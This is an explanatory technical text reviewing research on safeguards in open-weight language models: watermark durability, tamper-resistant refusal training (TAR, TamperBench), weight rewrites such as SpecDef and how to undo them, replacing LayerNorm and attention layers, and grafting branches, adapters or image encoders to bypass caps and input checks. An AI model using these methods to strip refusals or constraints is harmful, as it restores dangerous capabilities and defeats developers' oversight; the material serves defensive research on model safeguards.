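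When Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models on German or mathematics, detection still fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject used for fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects. Merging several of these fine-tuned models recovered part of the loss. Training the watermark to survive one kind of change had made it durable mainly against that kind.

European regulators have nonetheless shown interest in marks built into the model itself. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content suggested that open-weight models carry "structural marking techniques encoded in the weights". In the terms used here, such a mark is a learned property. The final code is voluntary for companies that supply only a model, and the law firm Slaughter and May reports that it encourages them to build marking into the model.

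### Safeguards trained to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals durable by simulating the attack during training, much as Scharff and colleagues did for their watermark. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known method, TAR. TAR changes only the weights $\theta$, so the defensive layers that Özcan and colleagues mention are not operations in the graph.

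TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard. At each step, the training program simulates short fine-tuning attacks, measures how well the safeguard held up in the attacked copies, and adjusts the original weights to do better:

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

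The first term is large when an attack succeeds, and the second is large when the model loses general ability. The goal is to make an attack expensive. Tamirisa and colleagues do not consider attackers who can spend a large fraction of what the original training cost, since they could train their own model.

They tested TAR with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, mostly 500 steps long. On multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful for biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. After the attacks, models with earlier safeguards were back to between 61% and 66%, while the TAR model averaged 35.2%. The gain was smaller for refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, against 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

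The protection lowered the TAR model's general-knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology experiment. It was also less reliable against adapters and against some training settings unlike those in the simulated attacks, a weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues expected future work to fix easily.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by at most a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and convincing help), and every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack.

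TAR lowered the worst result for Llama 3 8B Instruct by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general test even before any tampering, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a serious loss of ability. The defences did better against a weaker attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. In the best case, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07.

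These defences can hinder a careless or poorly equipped attacker, but published estimates of their strength tend to be too high. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers find that the best methods last several hundred. Hossain and colleagues ran most of their own tests on models with at most 8 billion weights, though a few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

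### Removing the knowledge instead of the behaviour

TamperBench's experiments cover refusals, and a model that refuses may still have the knowledge it withholds. Developers can try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data, or remove it by unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Tse and colleagues are more doubtful about unlearning, reporting that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods and that users of a capable model can supply missing knowledge in the prompt.

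It might seem that a model which truly contained no information about a subject would at least be slow to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that this does not follow. In their simplest example, the input $x$ is either $-1$ or $+1$, the right answer is $x$ itself, and the model outputs $ax$ with one weight, $a$. The developer releases it with $a=0$. The output is then always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. But the error to be minimised is

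$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

whose slope at $a=0$ is $-1$. A single training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is perfect. The weight contained no information, but the graph was already suited to the task.

Rosati and colleagues also examined two versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned both on biology questions for 293 steps. The filtered version reached 58.5% accuracy on those training questions and the unfiltered version 68.9%, so filtering appeared to have slowed the learning. But when they rewrote the filtered version's weights in a form that gives exactly the same outputs and repeated the fine-tuning, it reached 69.3%. Rewriting can also slow learning, and a defence called SpecDef is based on this. After such a rewrite, the unfiltered version took 225 steps to reach 60% instead of 125, making it slower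 than the original filtered version, which took 150.

They conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering once the form of the weights is taken into account. Their data support a weaker claim. Each result averages three runs of one kind of fine-tuning, and on new questions the rewritten filtered model still scored 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered one, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. Their proof supports the more limited claim they make elsewhere, that removing information is not enough to certify resistance, though it can still be useful. A developer who wants a guarantee would also have to show that an attacker cannot easily put the weights into a form that trains quickly.

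No safeguard in the weights has such a guarantee yet, so moving a safeguard there makes it harder to remove but leaves it learned rather than exact. Kirchenbauer's bonus applies under any weights, but it disappears when someone runs the model with other software, even if an engineer merely forgets to copy it across. OpenStamp's offset stays with the weights wherever they are copied, but later training can erode it. Developers who publish their weights have reason to accept this tradeoff, since a safeguard in the code may last only until someone deletes a line. A company that runs the model on its own computers does better to keep the safeguard in the code, where customers cannot delete it and fine-tuning cannot weaken it.

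## Rewriting a model's parameters without changing its function

Deleting a watermarking step or fine-tuning away a refusal changes a model's outputs. But many different weights, and many different arrangements of layers, compute exactly the same function. For a graph $A$ with weights $w$, there are other graphs $B$ and weights $w'$ such that

$$f(B,w')=f(A,w)$$

Someone who holds the weights can therefore change the form in which the developer released the model without changing what the model does. The form affects what later training can do, so rewriting it can remove a constraint that training had to respect or an obstacle that made training slow.

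### Turning a constrained weight into a plain one

PyTorch lets engineers attach a *parametrization* to a weight. This is a function that the graph applies to the stored numbers whenever it uses the weight, like the exponential that kept the lender's weights positive in the earlier example. Lezcano's *Parametrizations Tutorial* describes several in common use. One of them, spectral normalization, divides a layer's table of weights by its largest *singular value* to limit how strongly the layer can magnify a change in its input. A table's singular values measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and the largest is the most it can stretch any input.

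Suppose the stored table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The stored table's singular values are 4 and 2, so the graph divides by 4 and uses a table with 1 and 0.5 on the diagonal. If training raises the stored 4 to 4.3, the graph divides by 4.3 instead, which gives 1 and about 0.47 on the diagonal. The layer still cannot stretch anything by more than a factor of 1. This guarantee is structural because it holds for any stored table other than all zeros.

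PyTorch also has a standard function for removing the parametrization, *torch.nn.utils.parametrize.remove_parametrizations*. According to its documentation, it sets the weight to the parametrization's current output by default. In the example, the plain numbers 1 and 0.5 replace the stored 4 and 2, and the division disappears from the graph. The layer still computes the same function. But if training now adds 0.3 to the first number, it becomes 1.3, and the layer can stretch an input by 30%.

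Lezcano gives an example with a different constraint, which requires each number in a table to be the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Removing the constraint leaves the numbers unchanged, and Lezcano notes that the weight still has the required values "but it is unconstrained". Engineers have an innocent reason to remove a constraint after training, because it is no longer needed and recomputing it at every use takes time.

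### Two exact symmetries

Rewrites can also change how fast a model learns. A *symmetry* of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its function the same. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) discusses two symmetries that a developer might use to make a model harder to fine-tune.

One comes from the ReLU operation. Multiplying its input by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a$, so a developer can shrink the weights before a ReLU and enlarge those after it by the same factor:

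$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)=(aW_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a^{-1}W_1x)$$

A network with one weight in each of its two layers, $W_1=2$ and $W_2=3$, turns the input 1 into the output 6. Dividing $W_1$ by $a=100$ and multiplying $W_2$ by $a$ changes the weights to 0.02 and 300, but the output is still 6.

Suppose gradient descent tries to raise the output with a *learning rate* (the number that sets its step size) of 0.01. Each weight moves by 0.01 times the output's rate of change with respect to that weight, which equals the other weight when the input is 1. The original weights move to 2.03 and 3.02, and the output rises to 6.13. The rescaled weights move to 3.02 and 300.0002, and the output rises to about 906. Someone fine-tuning the rescaled network would have to use far smaller steps, and the larger weight would then hardly move.

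In their work on removing information from models, Rosati and colleagues state that plain gradient descent on the rescaled network is exactly equivalent to gradient descent on the original with the learning rate for $W_1$ multiplied by $a^2$ and the rate for $W_2$ divided by $a^2$. With $a=100$, the two rates are multiplied by 10,000 and 1/10,000 respectively.

The other symmetry applies where two tables of weights follow each other with no ReLU or similar operation between them. A developer can insert any invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse:

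$$W_2W_1=(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)$$

For example, let $W_1 = W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $A = \mathrm{diag}(1000, 1)$. The first published table is then $\mathrm{diag}(2000, 1)$, and the second is $\mathrm{diag}(0.002, 1)$.

Sakamoto and colleagues consider both tricks trivial to reverse. The ReLU rescaling shows up as a mismatch in the size of neighbouring layers, which the holder can rebalance. For the inserted matrix, the holder can multiply the two published tables together, which cancels $A$, and then apply a *singular value decomposition*. This standard calculation writes any table as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect and $\Sigma$ lists the singular values. Sharing the singular values equally between two new tables gives

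$$W_2W_1=(U\Sigma^{1/2})(\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top)$$

In the example, the product has singular values 4 and 1, so each new table has singular values 2 and 1. The result doesn't depend on $A$, so the holder doesn't need to know what the developer inserted.

A developer could instead use training to search for an awkward form, which might leave no simple pattern to reverse. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They rewarded weights that lay far from the originals, or in a more sharply curved part of the error surface, and penalised changes to the outputs. They tried 29 balances between reward and penalty and three learning rates, but no run moved far on either measure while keeping the function intact. The ReLU rescaling reaches such weights immediately. The test was small, but it shows why a defender might struggle to use training to find weights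 that resist training. Their own defence, DLR-Lock, replaces whole parts of the network.

### Why a guarantee must cover the fastest form

A holder can use symmetries to speed up training as well as to slow it down. In the previous section, a rewrite let the filtered model learn about as fast as the unfiltered one. It used a symmetry of the attention heads, which multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Multiplying the weights that produce the queries by $\alpha$ (8 in that experiment) and dividing the weights that produce the keys by $\alpha$ leaves every product unchanged. The rewrite takes one pass over those weights and needs no data.

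Rosati and colleagues found a larger effect after removing an ability from BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. Retraining recovered the ability in 280 steps without rescaling and in 25 steps after rescaling with $\alpha=32$. They made this comparison only once. The rescaling would make no difference to someone who froze the query and key weights and trained only the rest.

They draw a general limit from this. Suppose a developer measures some feature of a model that all its equivalent forms share, such as how much information it contains, and promises on that basis that an attack will take at least $B$ steps. Then

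$$B\le \inf_{g}\ \tau(g\cdot w)$$

where $g\cdot w$ runs over the equivalent forms and $\tau$ is the number of steps the attack needs from each. The promise can be no stronger than the fastest form allows. It could still be a strong promise if every equivalent form were slow.

### How SpecDef makes a model hard to train

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, which is the most thorough attempt to use such rewrites as a defence. The developer applies it once, before release. The model's outputs stay the same, but the training error becomes so steep in some directions that ordinary training fails.

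A small example shows why steepness matters. Suppose the error depends on two weights:

$$\tfrac12 w_1^2+\tfrac12 L\,w_2^2$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w_1$ by $1-\eta$ and $w_2$ by $1-\eta L$. If $L=1$, a rate of 0.1 halves both weights in about seven steps. If $L=1{,}000$, the same rate multiplies $w_2$ by $-99$ at every step, so the error grows without bound. To avoid this, the rate has to stay below $2/L$, or 0.002. At a rate of 0.001, $w_1$ takes about 693 steps to halve.

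In a real network, $L$ corresponds to the greatest curvature of the error, $\sigma_1(H)$, where $H$ is the table of the error's second derivatives and $\sigma_1$ means the largest singular value. Rosati and colleagues prove that a layer's weights $\theta$ can force this curvature up:

$$\sigma_1(H)\ \ge\ \sigma_{r_1}(P)\,\sigma_1(\theta)\,\sigma_{r_2}(Q)\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2$$

$P$ and $Q$ stand for the contributions of the data and the other layers, $r_1$ and $r_2$ index one singular value of each, and the angles $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ measure how closely the directions that each part stretches align. In a small test network, raising $\sigma_1(\theta)$ from 1 to 1,000 raised the average curvature of the network's output from about 1.5 to 580. If the directions are at right angles, the bound falls to zero, so inflating one singular value in one layer may not be enough. Inferring the curvature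 of the error from that of the network also assumes that the model still makes large errors on the new data, as it normally does early in fine-tuning.

SpecDef inflates a layer as follows:

1. It decomposes the layer's weights as $\theta=U\Sigma V^\top$.
2. It multiplies the largest few singular values by a factor $\alpha$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$ and the layer into $\theta'=U\tilde\Sigma V^\top$.
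3. It inserts a compensating layer, $C=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top$, directly after the inflated one.

The two layers together give $C\theta'=U\Sigma V^\top=\theta$, so the function is unchanged apart from rounding errors. For example, if the layer has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and $\alpha=1{,}000$ multiplies the larger value, the inflated layer has 3,000 and 1 and the compensating layer has 0.001 and 1. Rewriting ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took less than 15 seconds.

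### Tests on Llama 3.1 8B

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which an unlearning method called ELM had removed knowledge useful for biological weapons. They inflated the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Then they fine-tuned the model on biology questions for up to 510 steps, with three runs at each of five learning rates. They stopped a run when the model answered more than 60% of held-out questions correctly or when it collapsed, meaning that its perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Collapse counts as a success for the defender because an attacker wants a working model.

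They put ten earlier defences through the same test, including TAR, the filtered model from the previous section, and RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal signals on harmful text resemble noise. The table gives the average number of steps some of them took to reach 60% accuracy. For models that did not reach this target, it shows the accuracy after 510 steps in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy before | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
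|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Not reached (47%) | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached (31%) | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 41% | – | Not reached (48%) | 126 |
| ELM with SpecDef, $\alpha=10{,}000$ | 20% | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

Several defences look strong when tested only at a low learning rate. TAR gained less than two percentage points in 510 steps at the lowest rate, but a rate ten times higher broke it in 66 steps. At the highest rate, all ten earlier defences failed within 20 to 126 steps. Every SpecDef run collapsed within about ten steps, with average accuracy below 20% at each rate.

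Performance in ordinary use barely changed, even with $\alpha$ at one billion. Scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most one point, and some went up.

The results depend on inflating the weights enough. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, some runs at the lowest learning rate did not collapse, and average accuracy rose to 42%. Training the model to answer harmful questions was harder to block than training it for the biology test. At $\alpha=10{,}000$, some of the harmful-question runs survived at most learning rates, and they did not all collapse until the next value tried, one million. Rosati and colleagues also tried three training methods that adjust to curvature. The most successful, Muon, still worked at $\alpha=1{,}000$, but all its runs collapsed at 100,000.

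A little inflation can help an attacker. Several earlier defences seem to work by making the error surface unusually flat for harmful data, so that small training steps achieve nothing. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to 20 layers of models with these defences, with $\alpha$ at only 10. RepNoise had kept accuracy at 46% after 510 steps, but the rewritten RepNoise model reached 63% in 26 steps. The same rewrite therefore acted as a defence at one setting and an attack at another, without changing the outputs before training in either case.

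### Undoing the inflation

SpecDef itself is easy to reverse because, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, an adversary can combine each inflated layer with its compensating layer. In the example above, multiplying 3,000 by 0.001 gives back the original 3. A developer could look for a less obvious way to inflate the weights that left no such pair to combine. Rosati and colleagues therefore asked whether any method of this kind could withstand an informed adversary, and they answered with two theorems.

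Theorem 7 shows that a rewrite that preserves a network's function can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the tables of weights. The theorem assumes a feed-forward network, in which data pass through layers without looping back. The inputs must be limited in size, and the operations between layers must not greatly magnify what passes through them. The first two derivatives of these operations must be similarly limited. Most common operations roughly satisfy these conditions. Every part of the curvature formula except the weights then has a ceiling.

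Theorem 8 gives the price of bringing large weights back down. Let a network have $n$ layers, and let $M$ be the largest singular value in any of them. Adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers is enough to bring the largest singular value down to

$$M^{1/k}$$

The proof splits each layer into $k$ layers that share the stretching equally. For $k=3$:

$$U\Sigma V^\top=(U\Sigma^{1/3}U^\top)(U\Sigma^{1/3}U^\top)(U\Sigma^{1/3}V^\top)$$

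If $M=1{,}000{,}000$, its cube root is 100, so adding $2n$ layers is enough to reduce the largest singular value to 100. The function stays the same because $100\times100\times100=1{,}000{,}000$. A 32-layer network would grow to 96 layers.

The defender gains little from a larger $M$. Squaring it from a million to a trillion would raise $k$ only from 3 to 6, and the number of added layers from $2n$ to $5n$. The defender can choose any $M$ that the computer's arithmetic can handle, but the number of layers the attacker must add grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

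Theorem 8 concerns the size of the weights and does not prove that fast training returns. Rosati and colleagues tested whether it does by inflating one layer of the Llama model and then splitting it. The table shows the number of steps needed to reach 60% on the biology questions.

| Layers added | $\alpha=100{,}000$ | $\alpha=1{,}000{,}000$ | $\alpha=1{,}000{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
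| 1 | 130 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | Collapsed |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Training worked whenever the relevant root of $\alpha$ was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. For example, one added layer was enough for $\alpha=100{,}000$ because its square root is about 316.

Splitting requires more resources when the defender has inflated the whole network, because moderately large values in many layers multiply together. Rosati and colleagues tried this on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, which SpecDef's compensating layers had enlarged to 876 million. Restoring normal training took about four times as many weights for $\alpha=100{,}000$ and about ten times as many for $\alpha=10{,}000{,}000$. They report that splitting increased the time per training step from 2.7 seconds to 7.5.

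These figures are upper bounds on the resources the attacker needs, because the theorem proves only that the added layers are enough. Against SpecDef as published, combining the paired layers would take fewer resources and shrink the model. The theorems also cover fewer defences than some of the paper's wording suggests. Rosati and colleagues write that the attack applies to any open-weight method that maximises the time harmful training takes. But their measurements show that RepNoise, TAR and the other earlier defences they examined barely change the singular values, and they say their framework does not rule out that kind of defence, so the evidence against those methods is experimental.

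### Preventing accidents and stopping adversaries

Rosati and colleagues recommend methods like SpecDef only for *safety*, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and not for *security*, where somebody is. Such a method could, for example, keep a user from weakening a model's refusals by accident. They expect the difficulty of undoing it to deter people with little skill or computing power, but not a state that wanted help with weapons. Their analysis leaves out attackers with the resources to train a model from scratch or distil one.

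Even for preventing accidents, SpecDef has a serious drawback, because it blocks training on all data. If a hospital tried to adapt a protected model to its own records, the model would collapse just as it would for an attacker. Many people download open-weight models to fine-tune them, so harmless users would also have a reason to undo the rewrite. Rosati and colleagues hope that later methods can slow training only on chosen kinds of data.

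## Replacing parts of a model and adding new ones

A final sigmoid or a watermarking step is easy to leave out because no later step uses its output. A developer could instead put a constraint in the middle of the graph and train the model with it in place, so that later layers depend on it. Deleting the constraint would then ruin the model. But someone who can also train the model can replace the constraint with a different operation and let the weights adjust. Engineers already replace ordinary parts of language models this way, for reasons unrelated to safeguards, and their results indicate how difficult this is.

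### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

Nearly all large language models contain LayerNorm or a close relative. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and LayerNorm rescales that list before the next layer reads it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\,\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the numbers in $x$, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation (how widely they spread), and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied, the result has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 whatever the weights of the earlier layers are, unless the numbers in $x$ are all nearly the same. So LayerNorm enforces a structural guarantee, and the later layers depend on it because they have never received any other kind of input.

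For example, LayerNorm turns both $(2,6)$ and $(4,12)$ into $(-1,1)$, since it subtracts each list's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which is 2 for the first list and 4 for the second. If an engineer replaces the standard deviation with a constant 3, the two lists become about $(-0.67,0.67)$ and $(-1.33,1.33)$, which later layers could probably be trained to handle. But an unusual list such as $(200,600)$, which LayerNorm would also turn into $(-1,1)$, becomes about $(-67,67)$.

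Researchers who study the inner workings of language models would like to make this replacement, because dividing by $\sigma$ makes it hard to trace what each part of a model contributes. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did it for the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Replacing every $\sigma$ with a constant at once permanently broke the model. Its *loss*, the average of $-\log p$ where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, stayed far above 20 or became undefined. Guessing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of about 11. Replacing $\sigma$ in a few layers at a time, with some fine-tuning after each change, worked and took about two hours on one graphics processor.

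Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion weights. They separately replaced the LayerNorms that feed different parts of a layer, making 145 replacements in GPT-2 XL, with only four to six training steps between replacements. They also added a penalty to the training error for differences in $\sigma$ between tokens. As a control, they fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in.

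| Model | Fine-tuning steps | GPU-hours | Rise in loss over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 1.5 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 3.5 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 8 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 26 | 0.025 |

A rise of 0.025 means the model gives the correct token about 2.5% less probability on a typical step. Further training did not close the gap. Heimersheim considers a rise of 0.05 significant by modern standards and would not expect a company to accept it in a product. It is roughly the difference between a model with 117 million weights and one with 93 million. Someone who wanted to remove a constraint might gladly accept that rise.

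On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.5 for the control. Baroni and colleagues traced this to three of the 10,000 samples, which contained characters or combinations of characters missing from the fine-tuning data, such as a page break after a new line. The loss on single tokens in these samples reached about five million. On a typical token, the altered model did almost as well as the original.

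One would expect this if fine-tuning had replaced a structural guarantee with a learned property. LayerNorm controls the size of the numbers for any text, while the altered model had only learned to keep them steady on text like its training data. Baroni and colleagues did not establish that oversized numbers caused the three failures, but they found that the altered models were too confident in general.

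Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, base their explanation on the last LayerNorm, which comes just before the model scores the possible next tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73%, and doubling both scores raises that to 88%. Without the last LayerNorm, training can therefore lower the loss on tokens the model already gets right just by enlarging the numbers used to compute the scores. The LayerNorm's output stays the same when every number entering it is doubled.

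They also found that the replacements need not happen one by one. Their method mixes each LayerNorm with a fixed rescaling and moves a single dial, $g$, from 1 to 0 for the whole model during fine-tuning:

$$g\cdot(\text{LayerNorm})+(1-g)\cdot(\text{fixed rescaling})$$

They added a penalty that held the final numbers near a fixed size. GPT-2 XL's loss on The Pile was then 2.53 if they kept the last LayerNorm and 2.65 if they replaced it too. So the collapse Heimersheim saw happened because the change was sudden. A part that a model depends on is hard to delete, but much easier to replace gradually.

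LayerNorm may be unusually easy to replace, though. Heimersheim chose a constant because $\sigma$ hardly varies between tokens, except for the first token in a text and the tokens that mark where a text ends. A part whose behaviour depends heavily on its input should be harder to replace.

### Exchanging the attention layers

Attention is one part of a model that engineers can replace. An attention layer compares each token with every earlier one and draws information from those that matter. The software must keep data about every earlier token, so long texts use a lot of memory. *Linear attention* instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token. Training a large model from scratch with linear attention is expensive, so engineers convert existing models.

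Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, replaced every attention layer in several of the Qwen2.5 models, which have up to 72 billion weights. They copied the rest of the model, along with any attention weights that had a counterpart in the new layers, and then trained in three steps:

1. They trained each new layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it would replace, using 100 million tokens of text.
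2. They trained the whole converted model to match the original's probabilities for the next token, usually on about 500 million tokens.
3. They trained it briefly on longer texts.

Without the first step, the converted model was much worse, however long they continued the second. They report that conversion needed 350–700 million tokens of training data, less than 0.005% of what the original models' developers had used. The largest conversion took about 68 hours on eight GPUs and cost under $2,000. The converted 72-billion-weight model scored 77.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from the original's 83.4%, but it matched or nearly matched the original on most of the simpler tests.

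These conversions are weaker than short tests suggest. Goldstein and colleagues themselves report weaknesses on long texts and complex reasoning, and later tests found severe ones. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) hid facts in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and asked models to retrieve them. The original 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model found all of them, while a RADLADS conversion of it found 0.1%. The conversion averaged 10.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 49.0% for the original.

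Raje and colleagues attribute such failures to how earlier methods train the converted model. During training it always continues text that somebody else has written, but in use it continues its own, so one mistake distorts the summary and everything the model writes afterwards. Their method, OPAL, adds a stage in which the converted model writes at length and the original model grades every token, so the converted model practises recovering from its own errors. They start with passages of 512 tokens and double the length whenever progress stalls, up to 32,000.

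OPAL replaces 75% of the attention layers, keeping every fourth, and uses about 3 billion tokens, 2 billion of them generated by the converted model itself. The table compares two models before and after conversion. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Converted | MiMo-7B | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from long texts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
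| Mathematics, average of all tests | 81.1% | 67.6% | 77.3% | 72.2% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 92.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.7% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 47.5% |

The converted models kept all of the originals' retrieval ability, 83% and 93% of their average mathematics scores, and 87% and 94% of their scores on tests of common sense. Scores fell most on the hardest problems, with the Qwen model losing over a third of its AIME 2025 score. AIME scores were still rising when training ended, so more training might recover some of this loss. In a controlled comparison with 400 million tokens of training, the Qwen model reached 33% on AIME 2024 when trained on its own writing and about 17% when trained on text from other sources.

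These researchers weren't trying to remove a safeguard, so their figures are only a rough guide to the effort that would take. A conversion also copies the original's behaviour, including the visible effects of any constraint. If a constrained layer kept some output below a limit, the new model would learn to stay below it on the text used for the conversion, but the limit would then be learned rather than built into the model's structure. Removing a constraint would also take less work than Raje and colleagues' conversion, because only the layers that contain it would need replacing.

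### Grafting

*Grafting*, which means adding new modules to a trained model's graph, is usually cheaper because the original parts can stay as they are. The simplest graft is a branch that runs beside the model and adds its result to the model's output:

$$f(x)\ \longrightarrow\ f(x)+s(x)$$

A limit on $f$ says nothing about the size of $s$, so it no longer limits the output.

Suppose a network sets the speed of a motor and its last operation caps the speed at 100 revolutions per second. For the input $x=1$ it gives 80. An engineer adds a branch $s(x)=wx$ with one weight, which starts at 0, so at first the combined system behaves exactly as before. The engineer then trains $w$ alone to bring the speed for this input to 130, using the error

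$$\tfrac12\,(80+w-130)^2$$

With a learning rate of 0.5, each step covers half the remaining distance. The weight goes from 0 to 25, then 37.5, then 43.75. The speed goes from 80 to 105, then 117.5, then 123.75, so it passes the cap of 100 on the first step. The original network still gives 80 and cannot exceed the cap.

The result depends on where the branch joins. If the engineer adds it before the cap, the system computes $\mathrm{cap}(h(x)+s(x))$, where $h$ is the network up to that point, and the speed stays at or below 100 whatever $w$ becomes. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control where the branch joins, because whoever runs the graph decides that.

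Adapters are the most familiar grafts. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a table of weights $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin tables beside it:

$$Wx\ \longrightarrow\ Wx+BAx$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With an inner width of 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Engineers usually set $B$ to zero at the start, so an adapter, like the branch on the motor, changes nothing until training begins. An adapter in the middle of a network cannot override a cap at the end, but it can override a limit on the table it sits beside, because $W+BA$ can stretch an input even if the graph guarantees that $W$ never does.

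Engineers also commonly add an image encoder to a language model so that it can work with pictures. The encoder is a network that converts a picture into lists of numbers like those the model uses for tokens. This leaves limits on the output intact but adds an input. If the graph contains a fixed check on the user's text, a request written inside a picture bypasses that check. Similarly, an engineer could add a connection from an applicant's postcode to a credit score in a model whose original graph had none.

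Nothing in a weight file can prevent grafting, because a graft can leave all the original weights unchanged. But a developer can try to make the training that follows more expensive.

### Making a model expensive to train

DLR-Lock, which Sakamoto and colleagues developed at Apple, is the most direct attempt to do this through the graph. It exploits a difference between running a network and training it. When a model runs, the software can discard each layer's result once the next layer has used it. Training works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how each weight contributed, so the software has to store the results from every layer or compute them again. A network with many layers can therefore need much more memory or computation to train than to run.

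A language model alternates attention layers with *feed-forward blocks*, which process each token separately. DLR-Lock replaces every feed-forward block with a long chain of thin layers:

$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\alpha_i\,U_i\,\mathrm{SiLU}\big(V_i\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)\big)$$

Each layer normalizes its input of $d$ numbers with a variant of LayerNorm, reduces it to $r$ numbers with the matrix $V_i$, and applies a smooth variant of ReLU. It then expands the result back to $d$ numbers with the matrix $U_i$ and adds a multiple of this to its original input. The two thin matrices hold $2dr$ weights, which is why the paper calls the design deep and low-rank.

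In Qwen3-0.6B, $d$ is 1,024 and each feed-forward block has about 9.4 million weights. With $r=32$, a thin layer has about 66,600 weights, so 141 of them can replace a block without making the model larger. The locked model does about as much arithmetic per token as the original, but training it normally requires storing roughly $3d$ numbers per token for each of the 141 layers. In general, the memory needed grows in proportion to $d/r$.

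Freezing the new layers and training something else does not avoid this, because the normalization step still needs its input during the backward pass. Sakamoto and colleagues attached adapters to the attention layers alone, but at their usual batch size, training ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Training worked when they recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, but the model never learned as well as with full fine-tuning. A part added after the last locked block would avoid the problem, since training it does not require backpropagation through the locked blocks, but it could use only what the model had already computed.

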